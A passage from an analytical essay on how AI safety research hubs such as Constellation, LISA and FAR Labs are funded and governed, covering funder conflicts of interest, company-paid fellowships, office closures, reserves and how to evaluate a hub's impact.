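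This happens at Constellation. Open Philanthropy has given Constellation grants and has been by far the largest funder of Redwood, a resident. Constellation pays Astra fellows' stipends from a budget that comes mostly from Open Philanthropy. Some of Open Philanthropy's own staff have also worked in the building, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying for their space. A researcher there could have lunch with an employee of the organization that funded both the office and the researcher's salary.

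In London, Open Philanthropy has similarly supported both LISA's office and some of the people training in it. It gave £1.26 million to Arcadia Impact, a charity whose projects include London AI Safety Research Labs (LASR), one of the training programmes that have used the office. The grant also supports LEAH, a separate London office.

A funder has good reasons to do this. It can see the full cost of a researcher and make sure that a promising team it supports has somewhere to work, and it may learn sooner that a project is failing. But the residents have more to lose by annoying the funder. A researcher who publicly attacks Coefficient Giving's strategy might worry about losing a grant, a desk and the goodwill of several neighbours, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving would hold a grudge.

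The range of research also narrows. If one grantmaker thinks an approach is hopeless, the people pursuing it may fail to get a grant and then find that the nearest hub has few subsidised desks for people without grants.

### The ties around Redwood in 2023

The anonymous critics who complained about Constellation's lunches in March 2023 were at least as worried about its funding. They counted just over $21 million in grants to Redwood, which then ran Constellation, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the total was for the office. FTX's charitable fund had promised another $6.6 million but never paid it.

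The critics listed several ties between Redwood and its main funder:

- One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board.
- Another member of Redwood's board was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker.
- Two of Redwood's leaders had, or had once had, relationships with a different grantmaker there.
- Many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

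The critics thought that these conflicts might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much money. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Redwood, in 2021, was for $10 million, when Redwood had little record beyond its founders' reputations. The critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which had about as many people working on alignment and received around $3 million a year. Some of that gap is due to pay, since the critics estimated that Redwood's salaries were two or three times as high as a university's.

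They also argued that Redwood had little reason to publish its work for outside funders. Open Philanthropy already knew Redwood's plans from its board and its office, so a clear public paper would not have helped Redwood much with its next grant. Other funders and researchers lacked this access and found it harder to judge whether the work was any good.

One reader replied that funders commonly hold board seats at organisations they support and that this is considered responsible. The reader noted that after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, people criticised its investors for having no board seats.

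This is a good answer about the board seat, because a director sees the accounts and can question the managers, while a grantmaker who reads an annual report sees only what the managers chose to include. The answer doesn't cover the marriage, the relationships or the shared office, which give a funder information but no formal duty to oversee anything. A board seat also becomes a problem if the director later helps decide on the next grant, because rejecting it would mean admitting that the charity did badly under that director's supervision.

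The critics put their claim cautiously and did not show that anyone with a personal tie had decided a grant. Outsiders would have a hard time finding out whether this had happened. Open Philanthropy did disclose one of the ties, noting in its record of the June 2023 grant that some of its staff worked from the office, but it did not say there whether those staff had helped to assess the grant.

The Open Philanthropy executive had left Redwood's board by the end of 2024. But an employee of the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has probably served on Constellation's board since it separated from Redwood. The funder may simply have kept a board seat at Constellation, the part of Redwood that ran the building.

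### One payer at a campus

Group leaders at Janelia don't depend on Coefficient Giving renewing a grant, because HHMI pays for the campus out of an endowment, a large sum that it keeps invested while spending a small part each year. A foundation that spends 5 per cent of its endowment a year would need about $340 million to support one of Janelia's new research areas, which each cost about $17 million a year.

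By the same arithmetic, a donor who wanted a hub like LISA never to have to raise money again would need to give it about $24 million at once, enough to produce $1.22 million a year. That is more than seven times what Coefficient Giving has given LISA so far. Few donors would give that much to a charity that is only a few years old, and one who did would have little control over it afterwards.

Alternatively, a donor can keep the investments and give the campus an annual budget. Flatiron works this way, so its directors still have to persuade the Simons Foundation that the money is well spent.

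Fundraising takes up more of a hub's time than its accounts show. FAR.AI reported no fundraising expenses in 2024, when it received $23.3 million in contributions. Somebody must have written the proposals and met the donors, and FAR.AI presumably counted that person's salary as management or research. In a small organisation, the fundraiser is often the chief executive, who is also the person best able to direct the research.

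In exchange for its freedom, a donor-owned campus depends on a single funder for close to 100 per cent of its money. Constellation's largest funder provides an estimated 70 to 92 per cent. At Janelia, HHMI keeps its share that high by banning most outside grants.

HHMI refuses grants from companies, so nobody at Janelia has to please a drug company to keep a laboratory open. This removes one conflict of interest that troubles the hubs. The remaining conflict is with the donor, who pays for the research, picks the subject and judges the results. A donor who enjoys the science, as Jim Simons did, will probably keep paying for it, but telling that donor that a favourite project has failed takes some courage.

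### The two company fellowships

Philanthropy used to be the only source of money at Constellation, but Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for the two company fellowships its team supports.

Anthropic takes several groups of fellows a year. It offers those starting from July 2026 $3,850 a week, or £2,310 in Britain, for four months, with a possible extension. Each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for computing power. Research subjects include how to supervise models more capable than people, how models work internally, and the possible welfare of AI systems. Anthropic's researchers lead the projects and mentor the fellows.

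Constellation is Anthropic's official recruiting partner for the programme. It manages applications and interviews and runs the workspace in Berkeley. There is another workspace in London, and some fellows work remotely. Applicants go through reference checks, technical tests and a research discussion. They need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic supports those on projects meant to make its models more capable.

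OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot. The first group started on 14 September 2026 and will finish on 5 February 2027. Fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. The fellowship's priorities include testing models for safety, overseeing AI agents and preventing serious misuse. Applicants sent questions to a Constellation email address. The deadline was 3 May, the same as for one of Astra's streams, so a good candidate could easily have been choosing between the two.

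| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds the fellows | Anthropic | OpenAI | Constellation |
| Length | Four months | Just under five months | Five months |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | Monthly, amount not in the announcement | $8,400 a month |
| Computing power | About $15,000 a month | Credits, amount not in the announcement | Up to $15,000 a month |
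| Mentors | Anthropic's researchers | OpenAI's researchers | Mostly from outside organisations |

Anthropic's stipend works out at about $16,700 a month, almost exactly twice Astra's. A fellow's stipend and computing power cost Anthropic about $127,000 over four months.

Neither company has published what it pays Constellation, and the amount depends heavily on whether it includes the fellows' stipends. If Constellation charged $14,000 a year for a desk, which is what a regular user of the Lightcone Offices cost, fifty desks in constant use by company fellows would bring in $700,000, less than 6 per cent of its 2024 revenue. If the companies also sent the stipends through Constellation's accounts, fifty people at Anthropic's rate would add $10 million a year, and a company could become Constellation's largest payer. Much of that money would go straight to the fellows, but Constellation would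 still have staff and plans that depended on it.

### Whether to take the companies' money

The fellowships pass on knowledge about training and testing the most capable models, much of which otherwise stays inside a few companies. A fellow who meets an Anthropic researcher regularly for four months learns which methods the company has already tried and which problems it can't solve. At a hub, the fellow can discuss the published part of that work with people from a dozen other organisations. Many fellows write papers, and those who don't join the company may take what they learned to a nonprofit or a government.

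Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models and tools, and OpenAI's fellows get credits for its models but can't use its internal systems. Fellows therefore mainly get access to people. But work on public models contains fewer company secrets and is easier to publish and easier for others to check.

Company money could also make a hub less dependent on its main philanthropic funder. If Constellation gets most of its income from Coefficient Giving, payments from two companies would give it somewhat more freedom to disagree with Coefficient Giving. But the companies build the systems that many of Constellation's residents study and criticise, so they may have a more direct interest than Coefficient Giving in what those residents publish.

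A company can influence research by choosing the subjects and mentors, even if it never asks anyone to change a result. Neither company's list of priorities includes research on regulating AI or slowing its development. Anthropic has offered jobs to more than 40% of the fellows in earlier groups. A fellow who hopes for such an offer may choose a project that improves Anthropic's safety methods over one that would embarrass the company.

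The difference in pay adds to this, since someone with offers from both Anthropic and Astra gives up about $33,000 over four months by choosing Astra. A philanthropist could remove that incentive by raising Astra's stipend to match, for about $41,000 per five-month fellowship, or $2.1 million for fifty. That seems a reasonable price for letting people choose their research subject without losing half their income, although it might lead the companies to pay even more.

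Constellation needs AI companies' trust to keep running their fellowships, and it also decides who gets a desk. Its staff might hesitate to admit a group that exists to campaign against Anthropic. They might also be right to turn the group away if its members had no interest in research, so it is hard for an outsider to tell a sound decision from a self-interested one.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, raised a more general objection in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an October 2026 appeal to researchers at the leading companies. He argued that safety work there does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once played down such dangers, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved.

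Bengio was careful not to condemn people who stay. He accepted that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and that this is a real reason to remain. But he has a stake in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, over seven times the total of the Coefficient Giving grants in the table above.

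Bengio wrote his letter for employees, and parts of it fit fellows badly. A fellow without access to internal systems contributes less directly to the next product, but also has less of the inside information that Bengio accepts as a reason to stay. Still, the fellowships lead many people into the jobs he wants employees to leave. Anyone who accepts his argument should worry about a hub that recruits for AI companies, while someone who thinks safety researchers do more good inside the companies will consider recruitment one of the hub's most useful services.

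LawZero's public money also matters to hubs because governments could pay for safety research on a scale that philanthropists so far have not. A hub with government grants, fees, several donors and some company money would be much harder for any one funder to control. But governments have interests too, and may want research that suits their national security plans or object when a resident criticises an official policy.

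I am less concerned about the fellows than about the host's finances, because a four-month project that ends in a public paper is fairly easy to judge.

 Nobody outside can tell how much Constellation depends on the companies until one of them, or Constellation itself, publishes the payments.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is recusal, where people with a personal stake leave a decision to others. A grantmaker who has a desk at Constellation, or whose partner works for a resident organisation, should not assess that organisation's grant. The grantmaker can still answer factual questions, since someone in the building every week knows things that a stranger would miss. The funder should record who stepped aside and, for each large grant, publish at least how many people did.

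Recusal is harder in a smaller field. If most of a funder's AI safety staff know the applicant well, there may be nobody left to decide. The funder can then hire a reviewer from another field, who will understand less about alignment but can tell whether the applicant did what it promised with the last grant.

FAR.AI stated in its 2024 tax filing that it has a conflict-of-interest policy and requires its directors and senior staff to disclose their interests every year, but it answered no to the question of whether it regularly monitors and enforces the policy. FAR.AI has three voting directors, so it could fix this by spending an hour a year reviewing the disclosures. The Charity Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists no declared policies for LISA, but it also marks the charity as recently registered, so LISA may have policies that it hasn't yet declared.

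Hosts should publish their fees and the reasons for any discount, so that they can't quietly reward friends with cheap desks. A hub that does this can reasonably charge a new nonprofit less than a company. For a company fellowship, the host should publish the yearly payment and what it buys, listing stipends separately from the host's own income. The contract should also bar the company from reducing its payments over something a resident publishes.

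A cap on any one payer's share is harder. Suppose a hub gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from one funder and adopts a cap of 50 per cent. It can accept only as much from that funder as it raises elsewhere, so its budget will fall to $4 million unless it finds new money. Few founders would cut their hub by more than half to become more independent. They could instead set a limit that tightens over time, perhaps to 80 per cent in the third year and 60 per cent in the sixth. They could also count residents' fees toward the share of whoever gave the residents the money. A much lower limit for AI companies, such as 10 per cent, would be sensible for a hub whose residents test those companies' models.

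American tax law already places a weak limit on how much a public charity can depend on one donor. To keep that status, an organisation like FAR.AI must normally get at least a third of its support from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of total support. But grants from a donor-advised fund ordinarily count in full, so a charity can pass the test while nearly all its money comes from one person. The test doesn't apply to new charities for their first five years, and FAR.AI was still in that period in 2024.

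For a large grant, a funder should also pay for an outside review by people who have no desk at the hub, no grant from the same funder and no wish to work for the companies involved. Three reviewers working ten days each at $1,000 a day would cost $30,000, or about 0.2 per cent of Open Philanthropy's June 2024 award to Constellation. Outside review is even more important for a campus, because it has no other funder to question the donor's judgement. Janelia's outside reviews of its large projects are a useful model. A hub's reviewers should be free to interview people the hub turned away, and the funder should publish their report even if it is unflattering.

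## Preparing for a host or donor to withdraw

A hub can pass an outside review and still close because its funder changes priorities or its host no longer wants to run it. Lightcone closed a busy office in 2023 because it no longer wanted to run it. At least two of the three organisations based there found new premises quickly, but independent researchers had fewer options.

### The closure of the Lightcone Offices

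On 26 January 2023, Ben Pace told the office's users over its internal chat that it would close after Friday 24 March. They had 57 days to find somewhere else. Lightcone had originally planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel. It had bought the hotel with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, according to an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*

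Habryka, who made the decision, had lost confidence in the effective altruism and AI alignment community that the offices served. He had seen the offices as a way to help its members do more of what they were already doing. That was worth paying for only if they were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He increasingly doubted that they were, and if they were making AI more dangerous, better offices would help them do so faster. He guessed that research on training models with human feedback had made AI easier to sell and had drawn in a lot of investment. He also thought that the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

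The collapse of FTX in November 2022 made these doubts much stronger. Habryka saw FTX as an extreme case of a wider willingness to bend the truth for a good cause. But he had already written a long list of worries in October, so FTX can't have been the whole reason. The collapse also cast doubt on how Lightcone chose its members. Pace wrote that over the previous year he had relied heavily on whether people were in good standing in the community, which he judged partly by whether they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX.

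Lightcone had also lost one of its main 2022 donors, the FTX Future Fund, which was FTX's charitable arm. The fund had given Lightcone about $4 million, and Lightcone had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Neither Pace nor Habryka cited a shortage of money as the reason for closing, but an office costing $1.4 million a year is harder to defend when a main donor has just gone bankrupt.

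Pace thought eight weeks would let MATS participants finish their mentorships and give FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured, the three organisations based there, time to make new plans. He also offered to introduce people to WeWork, the landlord, so they could rent their existing rooms directly for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks. An organisation that did this would have kept its rooms but lost the meals and probably most of its neighbours.

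### Where the residents went

FAR.AI, one of the displaced residents, opened FAR Labs that same March and became a host itself. AI Impacts (2023) wrote in its newsletter that it had moved into an office with FAR.AI and other organisations, and thanked Lightcone for hosting it for a year and a half. Encultured's next move is less well documented.

Open Philanthropy supported the new hub, FAR Labs, from March 2023 and later recommended a further $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about $567,000 a year, half of what FAR.AI spent on the hub in 2024. A host is much easier to replace when the main funder stays, because the funder can pay whoever is willing to sign the next lease.

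Individuals had a harder time. FAR Labs had only about 30 members after six months, so even if all of them came from the Lightcone Offices, some 70 regular users had to work elsewhere. FAR AI also gave preference to organisations, which made it harder still for independent researchers. Some of the 70 may have gone to Constellation, and others presumably worked from home, a loss for anyone who had joined to be around other people.

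Lightcone soon went back to running a building, turning the hotel into Lighthaven, which mostly hosts events and programmes. In a later comment, Lightcone put the number of permanent residents at 10 to 20, including its own team. Most of the people who had depended on the old office had no permanent desk in the new one. Lightcone explained in the same comment that it now charges for most things because this makes social relations there less strange and sycophantic. Paying residents can also be franker with the host about whether the place is useful.

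### The grant that Redwood never received

Redwood was still running Constellation when FTX collapsed. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. The fund never paid the $6.6 million it had promised Redwood, which would have covered more than three years of Redwood's occupancy costs at the 2022 rate.

Constellation stayed open, and Open Philanthropy continued to fund the office. A hub that had signed a lease relying on the FTX grant and had no other large funder might well have closed. Redwood had laid off researchers in several rounds by March 2023, but its anonymous critics linked the layoffs to changes in its research plans rather than to the unpaid grant.

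Charities also risked losing FTX money they had already received. The bankrupt company's lawyers asked for donations back, starting with the largest. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a passage quoted in *FTX examiner report*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. The average was at most about $1.4 million per nonprofit. Lightcone offered to return about $700,000, but the lawyers refused.

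Bankruptcies like this are rare, but a host can take the simple precaution of waiting for the money to arrive before it signs a lease or hires anyone.

### When a campus changes direction

In June 2026, some scientists at Janelia learned that they would have to leave, although its donor, HHMI, is in no financial trouble. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reported that the campus was closing two research programmes and phasing out work on rodents. It would focus on *Danionella*, a tiny fish with a see-through head, and on AI tools to help scientists interpret the data. HHMI had planned to fund each programme for 15 years, but the one started in 2019 had run for about seven years and the one started in 2022 for about four.

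Six to eight rodent laboratories at Janelia must wind down. Their leaders have about three years to finish their projects and find new posts, and Janelia plans to give each an extra $1 million for the transition. Under Janelia's earlier offer for a new research area, a group cost roughly $1.1 million a year, so the extra money would pay for a little less than a year of work. It would total $6 million to $8 million, compared with an annual operating budget that Janelia has put at $130 million. Other rodent laboratories could stay if they changed their research to fit the new projects.

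The three years' notice at Janelia is nearly twenty times what Lightcone gave, yet two of the scientists who must leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed. One, a group leader, said that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken". Janelia had encouraged its scientists to take on slow, risky projects without publishing often, and it banned outside grants. Someone who worked this way for four or five years may now have a half-finished method, few papers and no record of winning grants, which makes for a poor university job application. Two people can't speak for everyone affected, and both asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

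Gerald Rubin, who returned to Janelia as head of biology, defended the decision. He called the scientists in both programmes first-rate, but said their work failed Janelia's test because it would happen elsewhere. Neuroscientists at other institutions were divided over the choice. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford, who already works with the fish, thought the field used mice too much. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington objected to spending so much on a niche subject while other funding was scarce.

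Rubin's test suits a donor that wants to add something new to science, but it puts successful scientists at risk because their subject can fail the test once universities take it up. The campus as a whole isn't shrinking. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* reports that Janelia expects the number of scientists working on *Danionella* to rise from about 10 to 100 or more.

HHMI has wide legal freedom to do this. In its policy on closing laboratories at universities, HHMI describes employment as at will, meaning either side can end it at any time without giving a reason, unless an authorised person has agreed other terms in writing. HHMI can also wait for a contract to end. Janelia advertises group leader posts of up to ten years, but McMurray describes the contracts as renewable five-year ones. The 15-year plan covered a subject, and no group leader had a contract that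 long.

### After the founder dies

Flatiron lost its founding donor when Jim Simons died on 10 May 2024, aged 86. He and Marilyn Simons had prepared for this by announcing in December 2020 that they would give up daily leadership of the foundation (Simons and Simons, 2021, *Announcing the Launch of Simons Foundation 2.0*). David Spergel, an astronomer who had run Flatiron's astrophysics centre for five years, became president on 1 July 2021 and took over Jim's supervision of the science. The couple moved to the board, to which Spergel reports. Spergel therefore had almost three years in the job while he could still consult Jim.

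Marilyn Simons was chairing the Simons Foundation's board when her husband died. In the announcement by the Simons Foundation (2024), Spergel described the organisation as "an in-perpetuity foundation", meaning that it plans to operate indefinitely rather than spend all its money by a set date. Inside Philanthropy's *Jim Simons Gave Billions for Basic Science* reports that the foundation had assets of about $5 billion at the end of 2022. Spending 5 per cent of that a year would provide $250 million for research and grants.

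These arrangements protect the foundation better than they protect Flatiron, because a future board could close the institute and give the same money to universities. That seems unlikely under the current president, who used to run one of its centres, but his successor may come from outside the institute.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle has had a rougher succession. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and his company and then his estate paid for it. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, the fund is replacing Ai2's general annual funding with a proposal-based system. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund would probably favour practical uses of AI over building large open models.

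Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left in March 2026 and joined Microsoft with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two leading model researchers. The change in funding helps explain the departures, though competition from companies mattered too. Ai2's board chair told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged and that it was still developing its own strategy.

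Ai2 has two protections that Janelia's group leaders lack. The three researchers who left for Microsoft were also professors at the University of Washington and kept those posts. The institute can also take outside money. It is part of a $152 million, five-year project backed by the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, which continues despite the departures. In November 2026 it received about $5 million from Google, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). None of this replaces a founder who pays for whatever the researchers think best, but it means Ai2 can apply to more than one funder.

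### What each side keeps

The table compares a resident organisation whose hub closes with a group leader whose campus drops the subject.

| | Resident organisation | Group leader |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Continues while the organisation has money | Ends with the job |
| Research money | Stays with the organisation | Stays with the donor, apart from any transition money |
| Staff | Stay with the organisation | Need new jobs, or a place in the leader's next laboratory |
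| Data and code | Normally stay with the organisation | Depend on the employer's terms |
| Equipment | The organisation keeps what it bought | Stays unless the campus agrees to transfer it |
| Premises | Lost | Lost |
| Daily contacts | Lost, unless neighbours move together | Mostly lost |

AI Impacts could write its newsletter as usual in the quarter it moved offices. A neuroscientist with a mouse colony and a custom microscope can't move so easily and may need a year to set up again, but still has a salary while looking for a new post. An independent researcher whose grant ends in the same month the hub closes loses their income and office space at the same time.

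A hub's residents are also less safe than the table suggests if the funder that withdraws pays their salaries too. They could then lose almost as much as a dismissed campus employee, and nobody would be obliged to give them severance pay.

Employers that give shorter notice can also provide severance pay and benefits. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, did this when it cut about 70 jobs, or 8 per cent of its staff, as it concentrated on Biohub, its network of biomedical research institutes. Lake reports in *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs* (2026) that those who left got 60 days' notice, 16 weeks' base pay, health insurance and $10,000 for other needs. The notice was only three days longer than Lightcone's, but together with the severance pay it amounted to nearly six months of income.

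### When a resident organisation outgrows the hub

A resident can also leave because it has done well. An organisation that grows from five people to twenty may want its own kitchen and locked rooms, and may no longer need the hub to find people to talk to. Its departure can cause trouble for everyone else in the building.

FAR Labs relies on members' dues for its daily office costs. Suppose an anchor organisation with ten of the 40 members moves out. If costs stay the same, the remaining 30 members' dues must rise by a third, which may push out another member and raise the dues again. A waiting list would solve the problem, but an unexpected departure could leave the desks empty for months.

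The host can ask large residents for more notice than small ones. One month is enough for an individual, while an organisation with a quarter of the desks should give perhaps six. When a large organisation leaves, the host can also offer it two or three desks so that its staff still come to lunch and talks. Contact with them may be worth more to the remaining residents than the dues, particularly if the organisation is hiring.

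### Reserves, leases and other protections

A founder should first build a reserve to cover the rent while everyone makes other plans. Suppose a hub costs $1.4 million a year and its founder wants to give twelve months' notice after the funder stops paying. If residents pay nothing and costs don't fall, the reserve must cover the full $1.4 million plus closing costs such as severance pay, accountants and movers. If closing costs are $100,000, the total is $1.5 million.

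Most hubs could manage with less. If a hub's fees normally bring in $532,000, or 38 per cent of its costs, and residents leave at a steady rate over the year, it would collect half of its usual fees. It would also save half of its food costs, which were $420,000 a year at Lightcone.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Twelve months of normal costs | $1,400,000 |
| Cost of closing | $100,000 |
| Fees still coming in | −$266,000 |
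| Savings on food | −$210,000 |
| Reserve needed | $1,024,000 |

Saving this amount over five years would take about $205,000 a year, or 15 per cent of the budget. If all the residents left in the first month, the hub would lose nearly all its fees but could also stop buying food, so the amount needed would change less than one might expect. Rent is the main problem because it stays the same however few people come in.

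Twelve months' notice is generous for a hub that provides only desks. Lightcone gave 57 days' notice, which cost about $219,000 at its normal rate of spending, and FAR.AI opened a new office in that time. Six months would probably be enough for most organisations, and a funder might prefer to spend the money saved on grants for independent researchers who have nowhere to go. A campus with 100 machine learning researchers, at the full cost of $265,500 each per year, would need $26.6 million to give a year's notice. Few campuses could save that much from their annual budgets, so their scientists need a binding commitment from the donor.

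A hub's funder can make a similar commitment by promising one final year of support if it decides not to renew. This lets the hub spend more of its money on current work. But the FTX grant to Redwood was also a promise, so the hub would be wise to keep at least six months' costs in cash.

The next thing to settle is the lease, because a host can't safely promise residents more notice than its landlord gives it. If the tenancy is month-to-month, a promise of a year's notice is worthless. With a long lease, the host may owe rent on empty rooms after the money has gone. The best arrangement is a lease of two or three years that the host can end early for a fixed fee or transfer to another organisation. If residents can take over their own rooms, as WeWork's tenants could in 2023, some needn't move. The membership agreement should then state the notice period, so residents don't have to rely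 on the host's goodwill.

Grants should be able to move with the people doing the work. A resident organisation that holds its own grant already has this protection, but a project under fiscal sponsorship does not. The project's agreement with its sponsor should let it transfer the remaining balance to another sponsor within a set time, such as 60 days. At a campus, the donor could let scientists apply for outside grants as soon as it tells them to leave. Janelia already allows departing researchers to apply through their next employer, but that is little help to someone who needs a grant to get the next job.

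Researchers also need the right to take their data and code when they leave. A resident organisation normally owns its work, but it should keep copies outside the host's computers. Campus scientists should have this right written into their employment contracts before any dispute over a closure. Publishing data and code under an open licence is simpler, because former employees can then use them like anyone else. Open publication won't work for material that could help someone attack a computer system or misuse a model, so the contract should name who will look after that material if the group breaks up.

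The last protection is money for winding down. HHMI's policy for university laboratories whose heads die, become permanently incapacitated or leave suddenly is a good model, although it doesn't cover Janelia. HHMI can keep such a laboratory running for up to two years. It requires a written plan that names scientists who will advise the remaining staff, and it tries to set aside severance pay at least six months before the end. If an employee moves to another HHMI laboratory during that time, HHMI transfers the money for their salary and benefits for up to a year, which makes it easier for another group leader to hire them.

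A funder closing several projects at a hub could copy that last rule by offering each researcher six months' salary, payable to whichever organisation hires them. For a salary of $130,000 a year plus benefits, this would cost about $81,000 per researcher. The funder should make the offer when it announces the closure, because the most employable people will start looking for jobs immediately.

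## Testing whether a centre helps research

Before paying to open a hub or keep one going, a funder needs to know how much the hub improves its users' research, compared with what they would have done elsewhere with the same time and money. A list of their papers doesn't show this, because good researchers write papers wherever they work. Nobody can observe the work they would have done elsewhere, so an evaluator has to estimate it from other people's work.

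The choice of those other people can change the answer completely. Imagine that a hub's users average three good papers in two years, while researchers outside it average two. The hub seems to add a paper per person. But if the host picked people who would have written 2.8 papers at home, the hub added only 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 comes from selection. In general:

difference between users and outsiders = effect of the hub + difference that would have existed anyway

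The same problem arises at a campus. Janelia chooses its group leaders from many applicants, and most of them would probably have done well at a university.

### Papers and job offers from Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic publishes results for its fellows, some of whom work from Constellation. In an early 2026 job notice, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A University of Chicago notice about the programme attributes that figure to a single earlier cohort. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. The range presumably reflects differences between cohorts.

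The newest figures, from a later Anthropic call for applicants, are lower. Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, of whom over 65% had published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of past fellows had joined the company. The programme may not have got worse, since recent fellows have had less time to publish and some people turn down job offers. Still, the results fall short of Anthropic's aim for its first cohort, which was for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Those fellows had six months, two more than fellows get now.

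Even 65% is impressive for a four-month placement, but little of it can be credited to the office. Anthropic selects fellows partly by testing whether they can do this kind of research. Its mentors then pitch project ideas, so fellows don't spend the first two months looking for a question. The stipend lets them work full time, and Anthropic also pays for their computing. Someone with all of this might well write a paper while working from home.

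Some Anthropic fellows work from home, with the same kind of mentoring and funding as those in Berkeley and London. Anthropic's published figures combine the three groups, but it could report their results separately. Comparing them would remove most of the effect of pay and mentoring. Some selection would remain, because fellows have some choice about where they work. For example, a person who stays at home to look after a child may also have less time for research.

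Job offers are even harder to interpret. A fellowship lets Anthropic watch someone work for four months before hiring them, so a high offer rate partly shows that the company uses the programme to recruit. Anthropic might have hired some of the same people after an ordinary interview.

### LISA's testimonials and hiring record

LISA has published detailed praise from its users. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told LISA that conversations at meals and talks had led to several research collaborations, and that his team saved time because LISA ordered food and some of the equipment. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs met her first full-time research hire in the office. BlueDot Impact found extra teachers there at the last minute for workshops with the British government.

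These examples are better evidence than general enthusiasm because each describes something that happened and how the office contributed. Joseph Miller, then an engineer at FAR AI, gave LISA another good example. He was studying a paper by Arthur Conmy for a follow-up project and could ask Conmy about it directly. Without the office, though, Miller could have emailed his questions, and Rumbelow would presumably have hired somebody else. The office's benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which might be a week's work for Miller and a great deal for Rumbelow, or very little for either of them.

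Henry Sleight made the strongest claim, on behalf of a MATS cohort. He called LISA "crucial and highly counterfactual infrastructure" and wrote that the cohort could not have happened without it. That is plausible for a group that needed a London office at short notice, although MATS might have rented one. Praise from MATS is also weak independent evidence, since both of its directors at the time had co-founded LISA and sat on its board. Neel Nanda, who had a smaller stake, praised the work of two people he had mentored at LISA through MATS.

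LISA also lists five papers whose authors included people working mainly from its office. They include *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", and an early paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating out the concepts inside a model. But LISA opened in September 2023. Four of the papers appeared online that month, and the fifth, *Copy Suppression*, followed in early October. Most of the research must have been done before LISA opened, so the papers show that LISA attracted good researchers but provide very little evidence about whether it helped their work.

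The hiring record has a similar weakness. LISA names the employers that hired its residents, but not how many residents left or how many looked for jobs and failed to find one. LISA also planned to choose residents mostly from people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, which employers look for too.

### Missing impact reports

None of the three hubs appears to have published an impact report in 2025 or 2026, though LISA may have carried out its planned reviews of residents' work without publishing them. When LISA registered with the Charity Commission, the public register had no description of its activities or their results.

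Training programmes have done better at evaluating their work. ARENA, a machine-learning course that has used LISA's building, published impact reports on its fourth and fifth rounds. According to a summary posted by Fox, the fifth report considers, among other things, whether ARENA attracted good participants and improved their skills. An evaluator could use these reports to compare ARENA's rounds, but they assess the course rather than the building, and a good course might do just as well in a rented university classroom.

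GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, tried offering shared desks in a new London office in 2025. Its annual report lists places people went after its programmes, including Google DeepMind and the US Senate. To judge whether the desks helped, a funder would also need to know how many people used them and what happened to similar people who didn't.

A hub could publish a modest report without running an experiment. It could count everyone who had a desk that year and ask each of them what was the most useful thing that happened in the office and what they would have done without it. Users will overestimate some benefits and forget others, but a funder would at least have answers from everyone, not just from five satisfied organisations.

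### What Ben Pace saw and what he missed

Ben Pace observed that few new collaborations between strangers began at the Lightcone Offices. His observation carries some weight because he was explaining why the offices were about to close, so he had no reason to advertise them. He also thought people there did little to help each other grow. The exceptions he named included a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI system's goals.

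In his interviews, Pace heard about good effects he hadn't known of, and he told Lightcone's users that the conversations had left him more hopeful about building something similar in future. However, he didn't list the effects, and people about to lose a free office may be inclined to praise it, particularly to one of the people closing it.

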